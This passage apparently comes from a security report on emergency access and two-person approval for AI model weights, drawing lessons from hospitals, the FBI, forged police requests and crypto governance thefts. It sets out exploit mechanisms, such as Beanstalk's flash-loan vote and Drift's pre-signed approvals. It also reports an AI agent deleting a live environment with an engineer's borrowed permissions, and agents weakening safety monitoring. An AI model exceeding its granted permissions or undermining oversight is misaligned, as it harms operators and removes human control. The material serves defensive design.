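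Evacuating model weights in an emergency can conflict with protections other than the two-person rule. Suppose a flood threatens the building that holds the only copy of a model with two terabytes of weights, and the egress limit is five megabytes a second (both figures are invented). Copying the weights out would take more than four and a half days. If someone raised the limit to a gigabyte a second, it would take 33 minutes. The power to raise the limit is therefore part of the emergency path, and a developer that requires two people to approve access to the file but lets one network engineer change the limit has left one of the two steps in a theft to a single person. At Anthropic, the copy would also run into the controls that keep weights out of unapproved storage and reject privileged requests from unapproved networks. A procedure that lifted all of these controls at once would remove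 most of the weights' protection at a time when unusually heavy traffic would not look suspicious.

A developer that already keeps an encrypted copy in a second data centre avoids all this. In an emergency, it needs to make the threatened copy useless to looters or salvage crews, which software can do by erasing that copy's key. One person could safely order this for a single site if the software first confirmed that another intact copy existed. Without that check, a saboteur could destroy the model by erasing the key at each site in turn.

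Some emergencies will happen on machines that the developer doesn't own. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Anthropic's main models on their cloud platforms, and the engineers who run those platforms have their own emergency access. Anthropic describes its two-person rule as approval by a second employee, but its published list of controls leaves open whether that employee has any say when a cloud company's engineer uses emergency access. This would matter less with better chips. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that decrypt weights only internally and hide them even from an administrator of the surrounding machine, so that an emergency login to the machine wouldn't expose them. They report that current chips fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, the protection depends partly on the machine's main processor.

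Forensic work after a theft is the hardest case to automate. Much of it needs only access logs and network records. If a suspicious file turns up online, a program can compare it with the original inside the protected network and report only whether they match. But investigators often copy the memory and disks of a compromised machine, and if the machine was running a model, the copy may include the weights. They also can't know in advance which tools they will need. In an SL5 enclave, they would have to get each new tool tested and signed before using it.

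Little of this work has to be done within minutes. If the weights have already been stolen, waiting an hour for a second investigator does almost no harm. If the thief is still inside, the urgent step is to disconnect the machine from the network but leave it switched on, which preserves the evidence in its memory. One person can do that without seeing any of the weights.

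## Does emergency access stay rare?

Povey argued for letting people act first on the assumption that they would seldom need to. Few organisations publish figures that test this assumption. The best figures come from hospitals, where staff use exceptions every day, mostly for work that isn't urgent.

### Norwegian hospitals

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a Norwegian patient-record system that relied heavily on exceptions. They concluded that staff used exception-based access too often and too widely for it to be considered exceptional. The log was too large, and the reasons recorded in it too uninformative, to audit for misuse.

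Hystad's master's thesis on access to Norwegian patient records, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (2014), describes two ways around the system's normal rules. The general exception covers lawful, normal access that the rules did not foresee. The user picks a reason from a list and goes ahead. The emergency button is only for real emergencies and usually takes more effort. Users may have to retype their password and repeat the request for each part of the record. The hospital is supposed to follow up every use as a breach of routine.

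In one month, staff at eight hospitals in central Norway used the general exception for 17 percent of all record openings and the emergency button 67 times.

Hystad gives 54,096 uses of the general exception and says that the 67 emergency uses were 0.07 percent of all openings. But 54,096 is 17 percent of about 318,000, while 67 is 0.07 percent of about 96,000, so the two percentages must have different bases. Most likely, 54,096 and 67 are counts of patients, and staff opened the records of roughly 100,000 patients that month. If so, staff used an exception to open the records of more than half of them. Later summaries of the study fit this reading, reporting that exceptions were used for about half of 100,000 records and by a little under half of the staff.

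Hystad also obtained a newer count from Sørlandet Hospital, a trust in southern Norway that used different software. In August and September 2013 its staff used exceptions 33,577 times, for these reasons:

| Reason the user chose | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Internal control or quality assurance | 10,031 | 30% |
| Inquiry from a clinician treating the patient | 6,733 | 20% |
| Finishing work after treatment | 4,844 | 14% |
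| Documents for public bodies, lawyers or insurers | 4,375 | 13% |
| Inquiry from the patient | 3,091 | 9% |
| Seven other reasons | 4,323 | 13% |
| Emergency button | 180 | 0.5% |

Most of this emergency access is for desk work. Over the two months, secretaries used it an average of 19.9 times each and senior doctors 7.6 times. The 588 secretaries together accounted for about 11,700 uses, roughly a third of the total.

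Use of the emergency button stayed rare, at 67 times a month across eight hospitals and 90 a month at Sørlandet. But even a doctor with a dying patient could reach the same records more easily through the general exception, which skipped the button's extra steps, so these figures don't show how many emergencies there were. Oslo University Hospital, which was due to adopt Sørlandet's software in 2014, decided to do without the button.

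### Eleven authorised doctors in Porto

São João in Porto, the hospital described earlier with special rules for genetic information, has only one route around those rules and logged every attempt to use it. Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues report in *From Legislation to Practice* that the hospital authorised 11 doctors, out of 906 users of the record system, to read genetic reports. Everyone else has to give a reason to get past the system's warning.

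In the first 15 weeks, in the summer of 2009, unauthorised users made 385 attempts and went ahead with 208, or 54 percent. Farinha and colleagues expected that in time only people who needed the reports would continue past the warning. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues followed the same log to the end of 2012 in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*. By then unauthorised users had gone ahead with 3,071 of 5,608 attempts, or 55 percent.

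The authorised doctors opened only 567 reports in the same period, so exceptions outnumbered permitted openings by more than five to one. The warning hardly changed who read the reports. Unauthorised staff made 84 percent of openings both in the 18 months before the hospital introduced it (842 of 1,001) and afterwards (3,071 of 3,638).

Ferreira and colleagues count the 2,537 abandoned attempts as unauthorised accesses that the warning prevented. That count is probably too high, because in 93 percent of these cases the user closed the browser window instead of pressing the button to decline, and some may have mistaken the warning for a fault and tried again. The three people who broke the glass most often also abandoned many attempts, which fits that explanation.

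The most common reason was urgency, given for 40 percent of the exceptions. For another 27 percent, users said that they belonged to the authorised group or should. The rest typed their own reason, and about half of those said that they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. Doctors need to read the results of tests they order, so these exceptions were neither emergencies nor misuse. The list of 11 names was too short for the hospital's work.

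The three heaviest users barely varied their answers. One chose urgency 134 times out of 137, and another claimed to belong to the authorised group all 131 times. The hospital should have added that person to the list if the claim was true, or someone should have challenged it if it was false, but apparently neither happened in almost four years.

### Overriding the pharmacist

Drug cabinets are a closer parallel to multi-party authorization than restricted records are, because opening a restricted record breaks a rule but doesn't skip a colleague's approval. Many wards keep medicines in locked, computerised cabinets, and a nurse can normally take out only what a pharmacist has checked against the patient's prescription. An override lets the nurse take a drug before that check when the patient can't wait.

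In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, went to a cabinet for Versed, a sedative prescribed for a 75-year-old patient before a scan. She searched by the first letters of the brand name, but the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. When she couldn't find it, she used the override, searched again, and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. The patient died. In 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and the judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

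People still disagree about how unusual the override was. Vaught told the Tennessee nursing board that nurses at Vanderbilt overrode the cabinets every day and couldn't get even a bag of fluids without doing so. Her defence said the hospital had encouraged overrides to get around delays between its new record system, the pharmacy and the cabinets. The hospital's medication safety officer testified that the hospital had solved those problems weeks before the death.

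Routine overriding would not fully explain the error, because the cap of the vial carried a warning that it contained a paralysing agent. But if Vaught was right about the ward, the override screen no longer worked as a warning. Nurses who go through the screen for a bag of fluids get used to going through it for everything, and it looks the same when the drug is lethal. Barrett and colleagues make a similar point about computer systems, where broad emergency access often skips safety checks and leaves more room for human error. Routine use can therefore do serious harm even if everyone is honest.

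### Why people keep using the exception

The main cause in Norway was that normal permissions did not match the work. Hystad ran a Delphi study, in which a panel answers several rounds of questionnaires and ranks the results. The clinical users on the panel ranked two gaps highest: too few rules that opened a record automatically, and too few reasons for users to choose from when no rule applied.

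It is hard to make emergency access rare by writing better rules. Sørlandet's software already tied access to treatment decisions. For example, when a surgeon books a patient's check-up a year ahead, the booking can give the doctor doing it access to the relevant records. Staff still needed more than 16,000 exceptions a month. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), Rostad's doctoral thesis, explains that care is often too unpredictable for strict rules and that access should adapt to the course of treatment.

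An exception is also quicker than getting the rule changed. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an exception takes a secretary 20 seconds and getting her permissions corrected would take two hours of forms and phone calls. She would have to use the exception 360 times before the correction saved her any time. At Sørlandet's average of about ten a month, that would take three years, so she is right not to bother. But the trust's secretaries made about 270 exceptions every working day, so one correction that helped them all would make up for the two hours in less than two days. Nobody who uses the exception has much reason to ask for the correction, and the people who could make it aren't delayed.

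People who use the exception seldom face consequences either. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each of Sørlandet's 33,577 exceptions, the reviews would take about 2,800 hours, or nearly nine people working full time for the two months. Checking the 180 uses of the emergency button would take 15 hours. Once an exception becomes routine, reviewing every use is no longer practical. Users soon notice that nobody asks about their access, and deliberate misuse becomes much easier to hide.

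Nobody checks the reasons users give for emergency access. Hystad cites a study at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, where a third of the heaviest users did not consciously choose a reason. The researchers interviewed 17 heavy users, of whom about half called the exception irritating and half said you get used to it. In Hystad's own study, users said they could pick the wrong reason from the list and were unsure what to write in the free-text box. Porto's system required a reason but accepted six blank ones.

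The burden falls mostly on conscientious staff. Some members of Hystad's panel said that granting themselves access made them feel mistrusted and watched, and as if they were doing something illegal, although the rules allowed it.

### Replacing repeated exceptions with tools

Barrett and colleagues warn that break-glass use can become "an everyday occurrence". They see repeated use for the same task as a sign that the normal tools lack something, and they want the organisation to build a safer way to do the task. For example, if engineers keep opening emergency command lines to restart a program that gets stuck, the organisation could give them a command that only restarts that program. The engineers would no longer need the broad access, and the log would show exactly what they did.

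At Google, a team may go through the past week's break-glass uses at its regular meeting. Barrett and colleagues say this creates peer pressure to use the narrower tools and improve them. The idea is sensible, but they give no counts, so it is hard to tell how rare emergency access has become there.

In Norway, Rostad used the logs to propose six additional reasons for the list, including referrals, requests from other hospitals and requests from patients. By 2013 Sørlandet's software had equivalents of four of them. They made the log easier to understand, but every use was still an exception, and staff wanted more reasons. A normal permission or a narrow tool would remove the need to override the rule.

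When Sørlandet introduced new access rules in 2012, staff complained that exceptions were cumbersome, so the trust granted wider permissions than it had originally wanted. This let more people read more records without giving a reason, which presumably reduced the number of exceptions. Rare use of an emergency path therefore doesn't show that access is well controlled, because removing the control entirely would also eliminate emergency use.

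### What carries over to AI developers

Hospital rates of emergency access are a poor forecast of the rate for model weights. Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021) explain in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* that hospitals keep access wide because a wrongly blocked request can lead to a death. Hystad, following Rostad, contrasts this with railway signalling, nuclear plants and banking, where the rule is to refuse access when in doubt. An AI developer can apply that stricter rule to its weights because few people need to read them and hardly any emergency requires one person to do so within minutes.

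The reasons exceptions become routine also apply here, probably more to research than to emergency response. An on-call engineer needs a short list of actions that a developer can foresee, such as rolling back to an approved version. Researchers are more like clinicians, since their work changes from week to week and they may need to run new experiments on the weights every day. If approval takes an hour for each experiment and an emergency flag starts it at once, a researcher with a deadline will be tempted to use the flag. After a few months, the flag could become the normal way to run experiments.

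A developer could keep researchers from using emergency access for routine work by giving them a tool that runs experiments on protected servers and returns only the results. A researcher who needs a model's test scores would then have no reason to request its weights. The tool has to be fast, because a researcher who waits overnight for results will go back to emergency access. It also has to limit what counts as a result, or someone could use it to extract the weights a piece at a time.

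Developers also need to compare emergency uses with the number of real emergencies. Suppose that in three months staff use the emergency path 40 times and approve 200,000 operations in the normal way. The emergency share is 0.02 percent, which looks excellent. But if the incident records show only six emergencies in that time, and each needed one use, the other 34 uses were for something else. Developers should count emergencies from monitoring and incident reports, because the reasons staff enter would make every use look like an emergency, as they often did in Porto.

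In the test described earlier, those 34 uses add nothing to the benefit of letting one person act alone, which depends on the number of real emergencies. But they probably make misuse more likely, because they give people practice with the emergency path and make a thief's request look ordinary.

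## How has emergency access been abused?

Between 2002 and 2006, FBI staff declared emergencies so routinely that many stopped asking whether there was one. Outsiders have also abused emergency access, some by posing as police officers and others by finding a way to meet the formal conditions of an emergency rule. More recently, an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks by itself, reportedly did damage with an engineer's permissions.

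### The FBI's exigent letters

US law generally bars telephone companies from giving customers' calling records to the government. In terrorism and espionage cases, the FBI could demand them with a national security letter. An agent needed approval for the letter from a supervisor, an assistant head of the field office, the office's chief lawyer and the head of the office, who signed it. In an emergency, a company could voluntarily hand over the records if it reasonably believed that someone was in immediate danger of death or serious injury.

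FBI staff developed a shortcut that met neither condition, according to a January 2010 report by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a telephone company placed an analyst in the FBI's New York office, where he could search the company's records on the spot. Prosecutors worked in the same office, so agents could get a subpoena quickly. When the prosecutors moved out, agents began giving the analyst an "exigent letter", which said that the matter was urgent and that subpoenas would follow, as they did in New York.

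In 2003 the practice spread to a new unit at FBI headquarters, where employees of three telephone companies eventually worked. The unit issued 722 of the 798 letters that investigators found. The FBI had not kept copies, so the investigators had to subpoena the letters from the companies, and they believe there were others they did not find. The letters listed 3,764 telephone numbers, or 2,222 after excluding duplicates and numbers that also appeared in later FBI paperwork.

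Most of the headquarters letters stated that subpoenas had already gone to the US Attorney's Office. In most cases nobody had sought a subpoena, and many letters went out when there was no emergency, according to *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* (2010).

The unit had no written definition of an emergency for much of this time. Its first head said "exigent" covered "rapidly moving events" that needed immediate attention, even without a threat to life. An agent who signed 61 letters said he signed whatever his analysts handed him when he was busy. Telephone company employees sometimes wrote the letters themselves, and one had a desktop icon that produced them. Staff used the letters in leak and fugitive investigations. One letter sought the calling records of reporters at the Washington Post and the New York Times, although the agent on the case had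 told nobody it was urgent.

Between late 2006 and April 2009, the FBI went back through the 2,222 numbers to decide which records it could keep. Its reviewers worked down a list of justifications and stopped at the first that applied.

| Result of the FBI's review | Numbers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found a subpoena or national security letter, issued before or after the request | 865 | 39% |
| Found none, but the number was relevant to an investigation open both then and now, so the FBI issued a new letter | 765 | 34% |
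| Found neither, but the circumstances would have met the legal test for an emergency | 57 | 3% |
| Found no justification and deleted the records | 404 | 18% |
| Found no records to delete | 131 | 6% |

The 3 percent figure is too low to use as the share of real emergencies. The FBI objected that its reviewers often never reached the emergency test, because an earlier justification had already applied. Of the 461 numbers they did test, 57 passed, or 12 percent. But these requests had the least paperwork, so that figure may be unrepresentative too. The FBI says a substantial number of the requests were real emergencies. The Office of the Inspector General concluded that nobody could reliably tell, because staff had not recorded why they wanted the records.

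The FBI mostly failed to follow up with the legal process it had promised. It found a subpoena or national security letter for fewer than two in five of the phone numbers. In partial figures that also cover some other requests, about 85 percent of the documents it found were dated after the FBI had received the records. In 2006, senior counterterrorism officials signed 11 "blanket" letters to cover the backlog, although the law does not provide for retroactive authorization. By then, the FBI had held some of the records for more than three years.

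Many signers thought the follow-up was the job of the agent who had requested the records. That agent already had them, so he had little reason to do the paperwork.

Staff eventually began to skip even the letters, requesting records on at least 3,500 numbers by email, by telephone, in person or on sticky notes. Company employees also gave "sneak peeks", in which they described a customer's records or invited agents to look at their screens. A senior FBI official compared the arrangement to having a cash machine in the living room.

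The FBI had no independent second person who could refuse. The law gave that role to the telephone company, which had to judge for itself whether there was an emergency, but the company's employees sat in the FBI's office and FBI staff treated them as teammates. When one employee refused a letter on his second day in the unit, the analyst who had brought it was "stunned", and the telephone company told the employee to accept the letters and make sure the legal documents came later.

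Both sides also assumed that somebody else had checked. Signers believed that lawyers had approved the letters. The head of the unit believed this because the telephone company's analyst had told him so, and he never asked a lawyer himself. A requester and an approver at an AI developer could make the same mistake, each taking the other's involvement as proof that a request is legitimate.

In October 2006, the company whose employee had once refused began requiring FBI staff to initial and date a statement that someone was in danger of death or serious injury. The employee received only 13 more letters. The inspector general was already asking questions by then, so the requirement may not have caused the decline. It was still a good idea, because a person who signs a specific false statement takes a much greater risk than one who writes "exigent circumstances".

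### Forged requests from hijacked police accounts

US companies may still voluntarily hand over a customer's records in an emergency, and since 2006 they have needed only a good-faith belief that someone is in danger. According to 2007 FBI staff guidance described by the Office of the Inspector General, a company can base that belief solely on a statement from the FBI or another body that an emergency exists. So anyone who can send a convincing statement from a police email address may be able to get a stranger's records.

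In March 2022 Krebs on Security, a news site about computer crime, reported that hackers were breaking into police and government email accounts and websites to send forged versions of what police call emergency data requests. The hacking group Lapsus$ was an early user of this method, according to the FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024).

The FBI issued that notice to companies in November 2024, after seeing more posts about the method on criminal forums. In August 2023 one criminal was offering lessons in it for $100. In December 2023 forgers were telling companies that a person would suffer greatly or die unless the companies supplied the information immediately. By August 2024 a seller was advertising government email accounts, guidance on making the requests, and real stolen subpoenas to copy. The FBI also urged police departments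 and governments around the world to secure their email (Krebs on Security, 2024).

The notice gives no figure for how many forged requests succeeded, and boasts on a criminal forum are poor evidence of success. According to the notice, a criminal posted photographs in March 2024 of a forged request to PayPal. The request cited a child-trafficking investigation and included a case number and a legal code, but PayPal refused it.

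The PayPal forgery shows the limit of Barrett and colleagues' preference for case numbers over free-text reasons, since a forger can invent a number as easily as a reason. A case number helps only if the recipient can look it up in a system the requester does not control.

These companies needed proof of identity through a separate channel. The FBI recommends that reviewers look for altered signatures and logos, check that the legal codes fit the country the request comes from, and contact the sender and the authority behind the request if they are suspicious. This advice would be stronger if reviewers called every time, because a good forgery arouses no suspicion. They should call a number the company had on file before the request arrived, because a reply to a hijacked mailbox goes to the hijacker. The call takes a few minutes, which a company can usually spare even when a life is at stake,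 as long as someone at the police department answers the phone at night.

AI developers hold their users' conversations, so they presumably face the same forgeries. They also exchange urgent instructions with other companies, as Anthropic did when it asked Amazon's cloud division to withdraw two models in June 2026. A forged instruction of this kind could cause an outage, which the developer could reverse. If a cloud company would also move or decrypt weights on an emergency instruction, a forger could cause an irreversible loss. The weakness exists wherever having a login counts as proof of identity, including emergency administrator accounts whose passwords someone has copied.

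### Borrowed votes at Beanstalk

In April 2022 a thief robbed Beanstalk, a blockchain service that issued its own digital currency, by following its emergency rule exactly. Users governed Beanstalk by voting on proposals, which were programs that ran if they passed. They got votes by depositing certain tokens. A function called "emergencyCommit" let users skip the standard process and run a proposal after only 24 hours if it had two-thirds of the vote, as the security company Halborn explains.

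The thief relied on a flash loan, a loan with no collateral that the borrower takes out and repays within a single blockchain transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the whole transaction is cancelled, so the lender risks very little and will lend enormous sums to a stranger. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* sets out the steps:

1. On 16 April the thief deposited a small amount of Beanstalk's currency, which gave him the right to make a proposal. He submitted a program that would transfer Beanstalk's assets to him.
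2. He waited 24 hours.
3. On 17 April he borrowed about $1 billion in three digital currencies, along with smaller amounts of two others.
4. He exchanged the money for tokens that carried votes, deposited them and voted for his proposal. It now had more than 78 percent of the vote.
5. He called the emergency function, which ran the proposal immediately and sent him the assets.
6. He converted the assets back, repaid the loans and kept about $76 million.

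Steps 3 to 6 took place in one transaction, so nobody could intervene between the vote and the theft. CertiK put the total loss at about $182 million. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement by the development team, gives about $77 million, counting only users' assets other than Beanstalk's own tokens.

The two-thirds threshold gave little protection because the thief needed the votes for only a moment and could borrow them. If everyone else holds V votes and the thief holds A, his share is A/(A + V), which is at least two-thirds when A is at least 2V. With 78 percent, he had about 3.5 times as many votes as everyone else combined, assuming that nearly all the votes in favour were his. Buying that many would have been prohibitively expensive for an honest user.

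Before running the proposal, the software checked that the proposal had started and had not already run, that 24 hours had passed, that it had not expired, and that it had two-thirds of the vote. The proposal passed all four checks, none of which tested whether there was an emergency.

According to The Paypers, Beanstalk's leaders blamed their vote-counting method, which did not guard against flash loans. Counting only votes held before the proposal was made would have stopped this attack. A delay between the vote and the action would also have stopped it, if someone could have canceled the action during the delay. Beanstalk's 24-hour delay came before the vote, when the proposal had almost no support and presumably looked harmless to anyone who checked only the tally.

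A company could make a similar mistake with a two-person rule. An administrator who can add accounts to the group of approvers could add one that she controls, use it to approve her own request, and then remove it. The log would show two approvals, and the software would have enforced its rule correctly. To prevent this, the software should count only approvers who were in the group several days before the request, and adding an approver should require two people.

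### Approvals signed in advance at Drift

The closest recent parallel to Beanstalk is the theft from Drift, a trading service on the Solana blockchain, on 1 April 2026. The thief seized the administrative powers of Drift's Security Council and took about $280 million, according to Fortune (2026). Industry experts suspected North Korea. Drift had configured these powers to act as fast as an emergency rule, though they were not explicitly one.

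Any two of the council's five members could approve an action. BlockSec (2026), a security company, found that the thief had used phishing or misleading requests to trick two of them into signing harmful transactions in advance. Signatures on Solana normally expire quickly, but the thief used a durable nonce, which keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely, to be able to submit the transactions later. On the day of the theft, Drift's team made a routine test withdrawal, and about a minute later the thief submitted both transactions. Four Pillars, a research firm, reports that the two approvals met the threshold at once and that Drift had set the execution delay to zero seconds.

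Drift therefore had no expiry time for approvals and no delay in which the other three members could object. Its low quorum, two of five members, also helped the thief. Suppose, for illustration, that a skilled attacker has a 20 percent chance of tricking each member, independently of the others. His chance of tricking at least two is 1 − 0.8⁵ − 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 26 percent. With a quorum of three, his chance would fall to about 6 percent. A low quorum means that honest requests rarely stall, but it also makes this kind of attack more likely to succeed.

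Attackers also still use the Beanstalk method. Blockaid, another security company, describes a series of vote takeovers in 2026, including one at a service called Unicly in which the attacker borrowed the votes for a single block, the unit in which a blockchain records transactions. These were ordinary votes without an emergency rule, and Blockaid blames low thresholds and the lack of a delay between passing a proposal and running it. In August, Term Finance, a lending service, lost an estimated $8.5 million, about a third of the money users had placed there, to an attack on its governance, according to The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026).

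Emergency access can also protect against such attacks. In March 2026 an attacker spent about $1,800 on tokens to push through a proposal that threatened $1 million at Moonwell, another lending service. The Block's *DeFi lender Moonwell faces governance attack* explains that Moonwell had given a group of keyholders, the "Break Glass Guardian", the power to override a vote and take control away from an attacker before the proposal ran. That power makes the guardians' keys worth stealing, so they need the expiry times and independent checks that Drift's council lacked.

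### An AI agent with an engineer's permissions

In December 2025 a service at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, went down for 13 hours. Four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change the system, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder. Such changes normally need two approvals, but Kiro was working with its engineer's broader permissions, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*.

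Amazon disputes this account. It says the interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions. It attributes the interruption to a misconfigured role, which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool or with manual work. It also says the Financial Times's report of a second outage at the cloud division is entirely wrong. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default before taking any action, and that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected".

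The dispute continued in March over a wider series of incidents at Amazon. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document had cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

The two accounts of the December outage agree that the missing safeguard was a second person's approval. Someone had a role that could delete a live system without it, and Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but an engineer has time to hesitate or ask a colleague, whereas an agent can delete a system seconds after generating the idea.

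Neither side says that the engineer was using emergency access, but an agent could easily inherit it. An engineer who has opened an emergency session may well ask an agent to find the fault. If the agent runs in her session, it has all of her emergency permissions, and the log records its commands under her name. Her colleagues get an alert that she has used emergency access, which they already expected. She may be honest and still give the agent access that nobody decided it should have.

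In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

### Keeping emergency credentials away from agents

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes that agents should hold no permanent credentials for changing live systems. Instead, an agent proposes a specific change, such as opening one port in a firewall. A separate system checks the proposal and, if acceptable, signs a certificate naming the operation, the target and the exact settings. The agent then takes the certificate to a broker, a program that has the power to make changes.

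The broker makes the change only if every one of its checks succeeds:

V = signature ∧ match ∧ time ∧ policy ∧ revocation ∧ state ∧ replay ∧ scope

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a single failure blocks the change. The signature must be genuine, the request must match the certificate, and the certificate must be unused, unrevoked and within its time limit. The policy must be the current one, the live system must not have changed too much since the approval, and the platform must be able to enforce the certificate's limits. The broker then creates a temporary credential for that change, which lasts 60 seconds on one platform and 15 minutes on Amazon's.

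With this design, an agent that had a certificate to restart a service could not use it to delete the service's environment, because the request would not match. The time limit would also have blocked approvals like those the Drift thief stored until he needed them. But the broker can't check whether an approved change is wise. If the first system had signed a certificate for deleting the environment, the broker would have allowed it.

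He and Yu sketch a proof that an untrusted agent can't change the live system without a valid certificate. The proof assumes that break-glass credentials lie outside the agent's path and that agents never share them. People who use these credentials need separate authentication and authorization, and an audit of what they did. An agent with an emergency credential could go around the broker, so the proof fails if the assumption does.

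He and Yu tested a prototype on 1,000 cases of each of nine kinds of invalid request or fault, and it blocked every one. The checks added a median of 28 milliseconds on one platform and 137 on the other, so the delay is no reason to skip them in an emergency. But the tests did not include an agent that had obtained an engineer's emergency credential.

In practice that separation is hard to maintain. Coding agents often run on the engineer's own computer, where they may be able to read her files and use accounts she is signed in to. A hardware key that she has to touch would stop an agent from starting an emergency session, but not from using one she left open. The simplest remedy is to allow emergency access only from computers on which no agent runs. She could still ask an agent on another machine for advice and type the commands herself, which is slower but gives her a chance to read them.

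He and Yu's emergency procedure also runs through the broker. An authorized person signs an override, and the broker checks the signature, carries out the action if the emergency policy permits it, raises an alert and records it permanently. An organisation that adopted the design would therefore still need separate emergency access for when the broker fails, and would have to keep agents from using it too.

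### Abuse at AI developers

It is hard to tell from public statements whether anyone has abused an emergency path at an AI developer. The unauthorised change to Grok's prompt in May 2025 may be an example, but xAI has not said whether the person used an emergency override or ordinary access. Theft of model weights through an emergency path would be even harder to recognise from outside, because the thief would have no reason to disclose it and the developer might see only a logged session with a plausible justification.

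## Does review after the fact deter or catch misuse?

After an emergency use, a reviewer usually has a log entry and a plausible explanation to work from. Their usefulness depends on the kind of misuse. Review works very well on hospital staff who keep opening a record they shouldn't be reading, but there is little reason to expect it to stop someone who needs to copy a file only once.

### A warning email the same night

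The best evidence on deterrence comes from a trial at a large academic medical center, described in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022). Between January and July 2018, the hospital's monitoring system flagged 444 medical staff who had opened, without permission, the record of a patient they were not treating. The hospital emailed 219 of them the same night to say that they had opened a record with no known work-related purpose and that unauthorized access was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email.

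| | Emailed that night | Not emailed |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further violations | 4 | 326 |
| Further violations involving the same patient | 4 | 313 |

The emailed staff knew that someone had noticed them, but they had not seen anyone punished, because the hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over.

Jiang and colleagues call the trial "nonrandomized" in their abstract and followed a reporting guideline for nonrandomized studies, but they write in their methods section that the hospital chose the 219 email recipients at random. They don't explain how it chose them, so it is hard to know which description is right. A manager who picked the recipients by hand might have favoured people unlikely to reoffend. But 90 of the 94 repeat offenders were in the group that got no email. If the email had no effect, a random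 draw would almost never produce that split, and a manager would have had to be extremely good at predicting who would reoffend. The email very probably caused most of the gap between the groups.

There are other reasons for some caution. The methods section includes a sentence about comparing hospitals' Medicaid costs, which has nothing to do with the trial and presumably comes from another paper. One of the three authors works for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. Neither problem changes the counts, which are simple enough to need little statistical analysis.

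The bigger doubt is whether these results apply to theft. Of the 326 repeat violations in the group that received no emails, 96 percent involved the same patient as the first violation. That looks like people following the care of someone they know, perhaps a relative or a colleague, whose records the hospital forbids staff to open without written authorization. An email warning them that someone is watching can deter them because they want to open the records again. Someone who steals a model's weights has no need to return after copying them, and the email would arrive too late to prevent the theft.

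The trial also began with people the system had already caught, so it doesn't measure how many others never snooped because they knew about the monitoring, which is the kind of deterrence that would matter for a thief. It also wouldn't have detected a warned employee who asked a colleague to look on her behalf.

The result does apply to misuse that grows by repetition, such as a researcher who uses an emergency flag to avoid waiting for approval. Software could message her the same night to say that no incident was open when she used the flag and ask her to explain. This takes almost no effort, but the hospitals in Norway and Porto, where the same people used exceptions for months or years, apparently never tried it.

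### Colleagues and a central team

Barrett and colleagues explain that Google divides review between two groups. A team reviews its own members' emergency uses because its members know what the work requires. If an engineer repeatedly uses emergency access to open something she probably doesn't need, her colleagues may notice even when she has disguised it well. An outsider reading the same log would not know which resources were unusual for her job.

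A central security team looks for outside intruders, who may break into one team's accounts and use them to reach another's. Suppose someone uses an emergency login to list the contents of a storage system on Monday, and on Thursday someone uses a different team's login to open a server that reads from that system. Each team sees one slightly odd event, and only someone who sees both can connect them. The central team can also set up tripwires, extra alarms that few employees know about, so an insider can't plan around them.

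Colleagues may be friends of the person they are reviewing, and they may want the team to look good. Barrett et al. note that an outside auditor can also be biased, because he may want the company to hire him again. At an AI developer, the colleagues who know most about access to weights also have that access, which makes them the most likely accomplices. For any emergency use that involves weights, the developer should probably have colleagues and an outside auditor read the log separately.

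The central team can't know every team's work, so it relies on the ticket or incident reference that the user had to enter. Barrett and colleagues say that these structured reasons have been key to reviewing on Google's scale. Software should match the ticket to what the user opened. It should also check who created the ticket, because an insider can file one herself just before she needs it. An incident opened by the monitoring system is much harder to fake.

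How much a reviewer can learn depends on the tool the engineer used. A narrow command leaves an exact record, but if she opened an interactive session, in which she could type anything, the log may show only that she opened it.

Recording the commands a user types is of limited help to reviewers. Barrett and colleagues say that a knowledgeable insider can trivially get around many tools that do this. For example, she could put her commands in a file with a harmless name and run the file, so that the record shows only one unremarkable line. A transcript of everything on the screen is harder to evade but awkward to read. Some programs redraw the whole screen, so the reviewer has to replay the session to understand it, and several sessions can run over one connection with their records mixed together.

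### Reviews that come late or never happen

Many public bodies run their payments and accounts on software from SAP, which offers emergency "firefighter" accounts. An employee borrows one to do something outside her normal role, and the software logs what she does so that an independent person can review it. Government auditors regularly check whether anyone reads these logs.

The Houston Office of the City Controller's *Information Technology Department Enterprise Resource Planning (SAP) Security* (2012) found that staff had used firefighter and other powerful accounts to reset passwords "without detection", including those of their own accounts and of superuser accounts, which have almost unlimited powers. The city produced and stored the logs every month but had no formal process for reviewing them.

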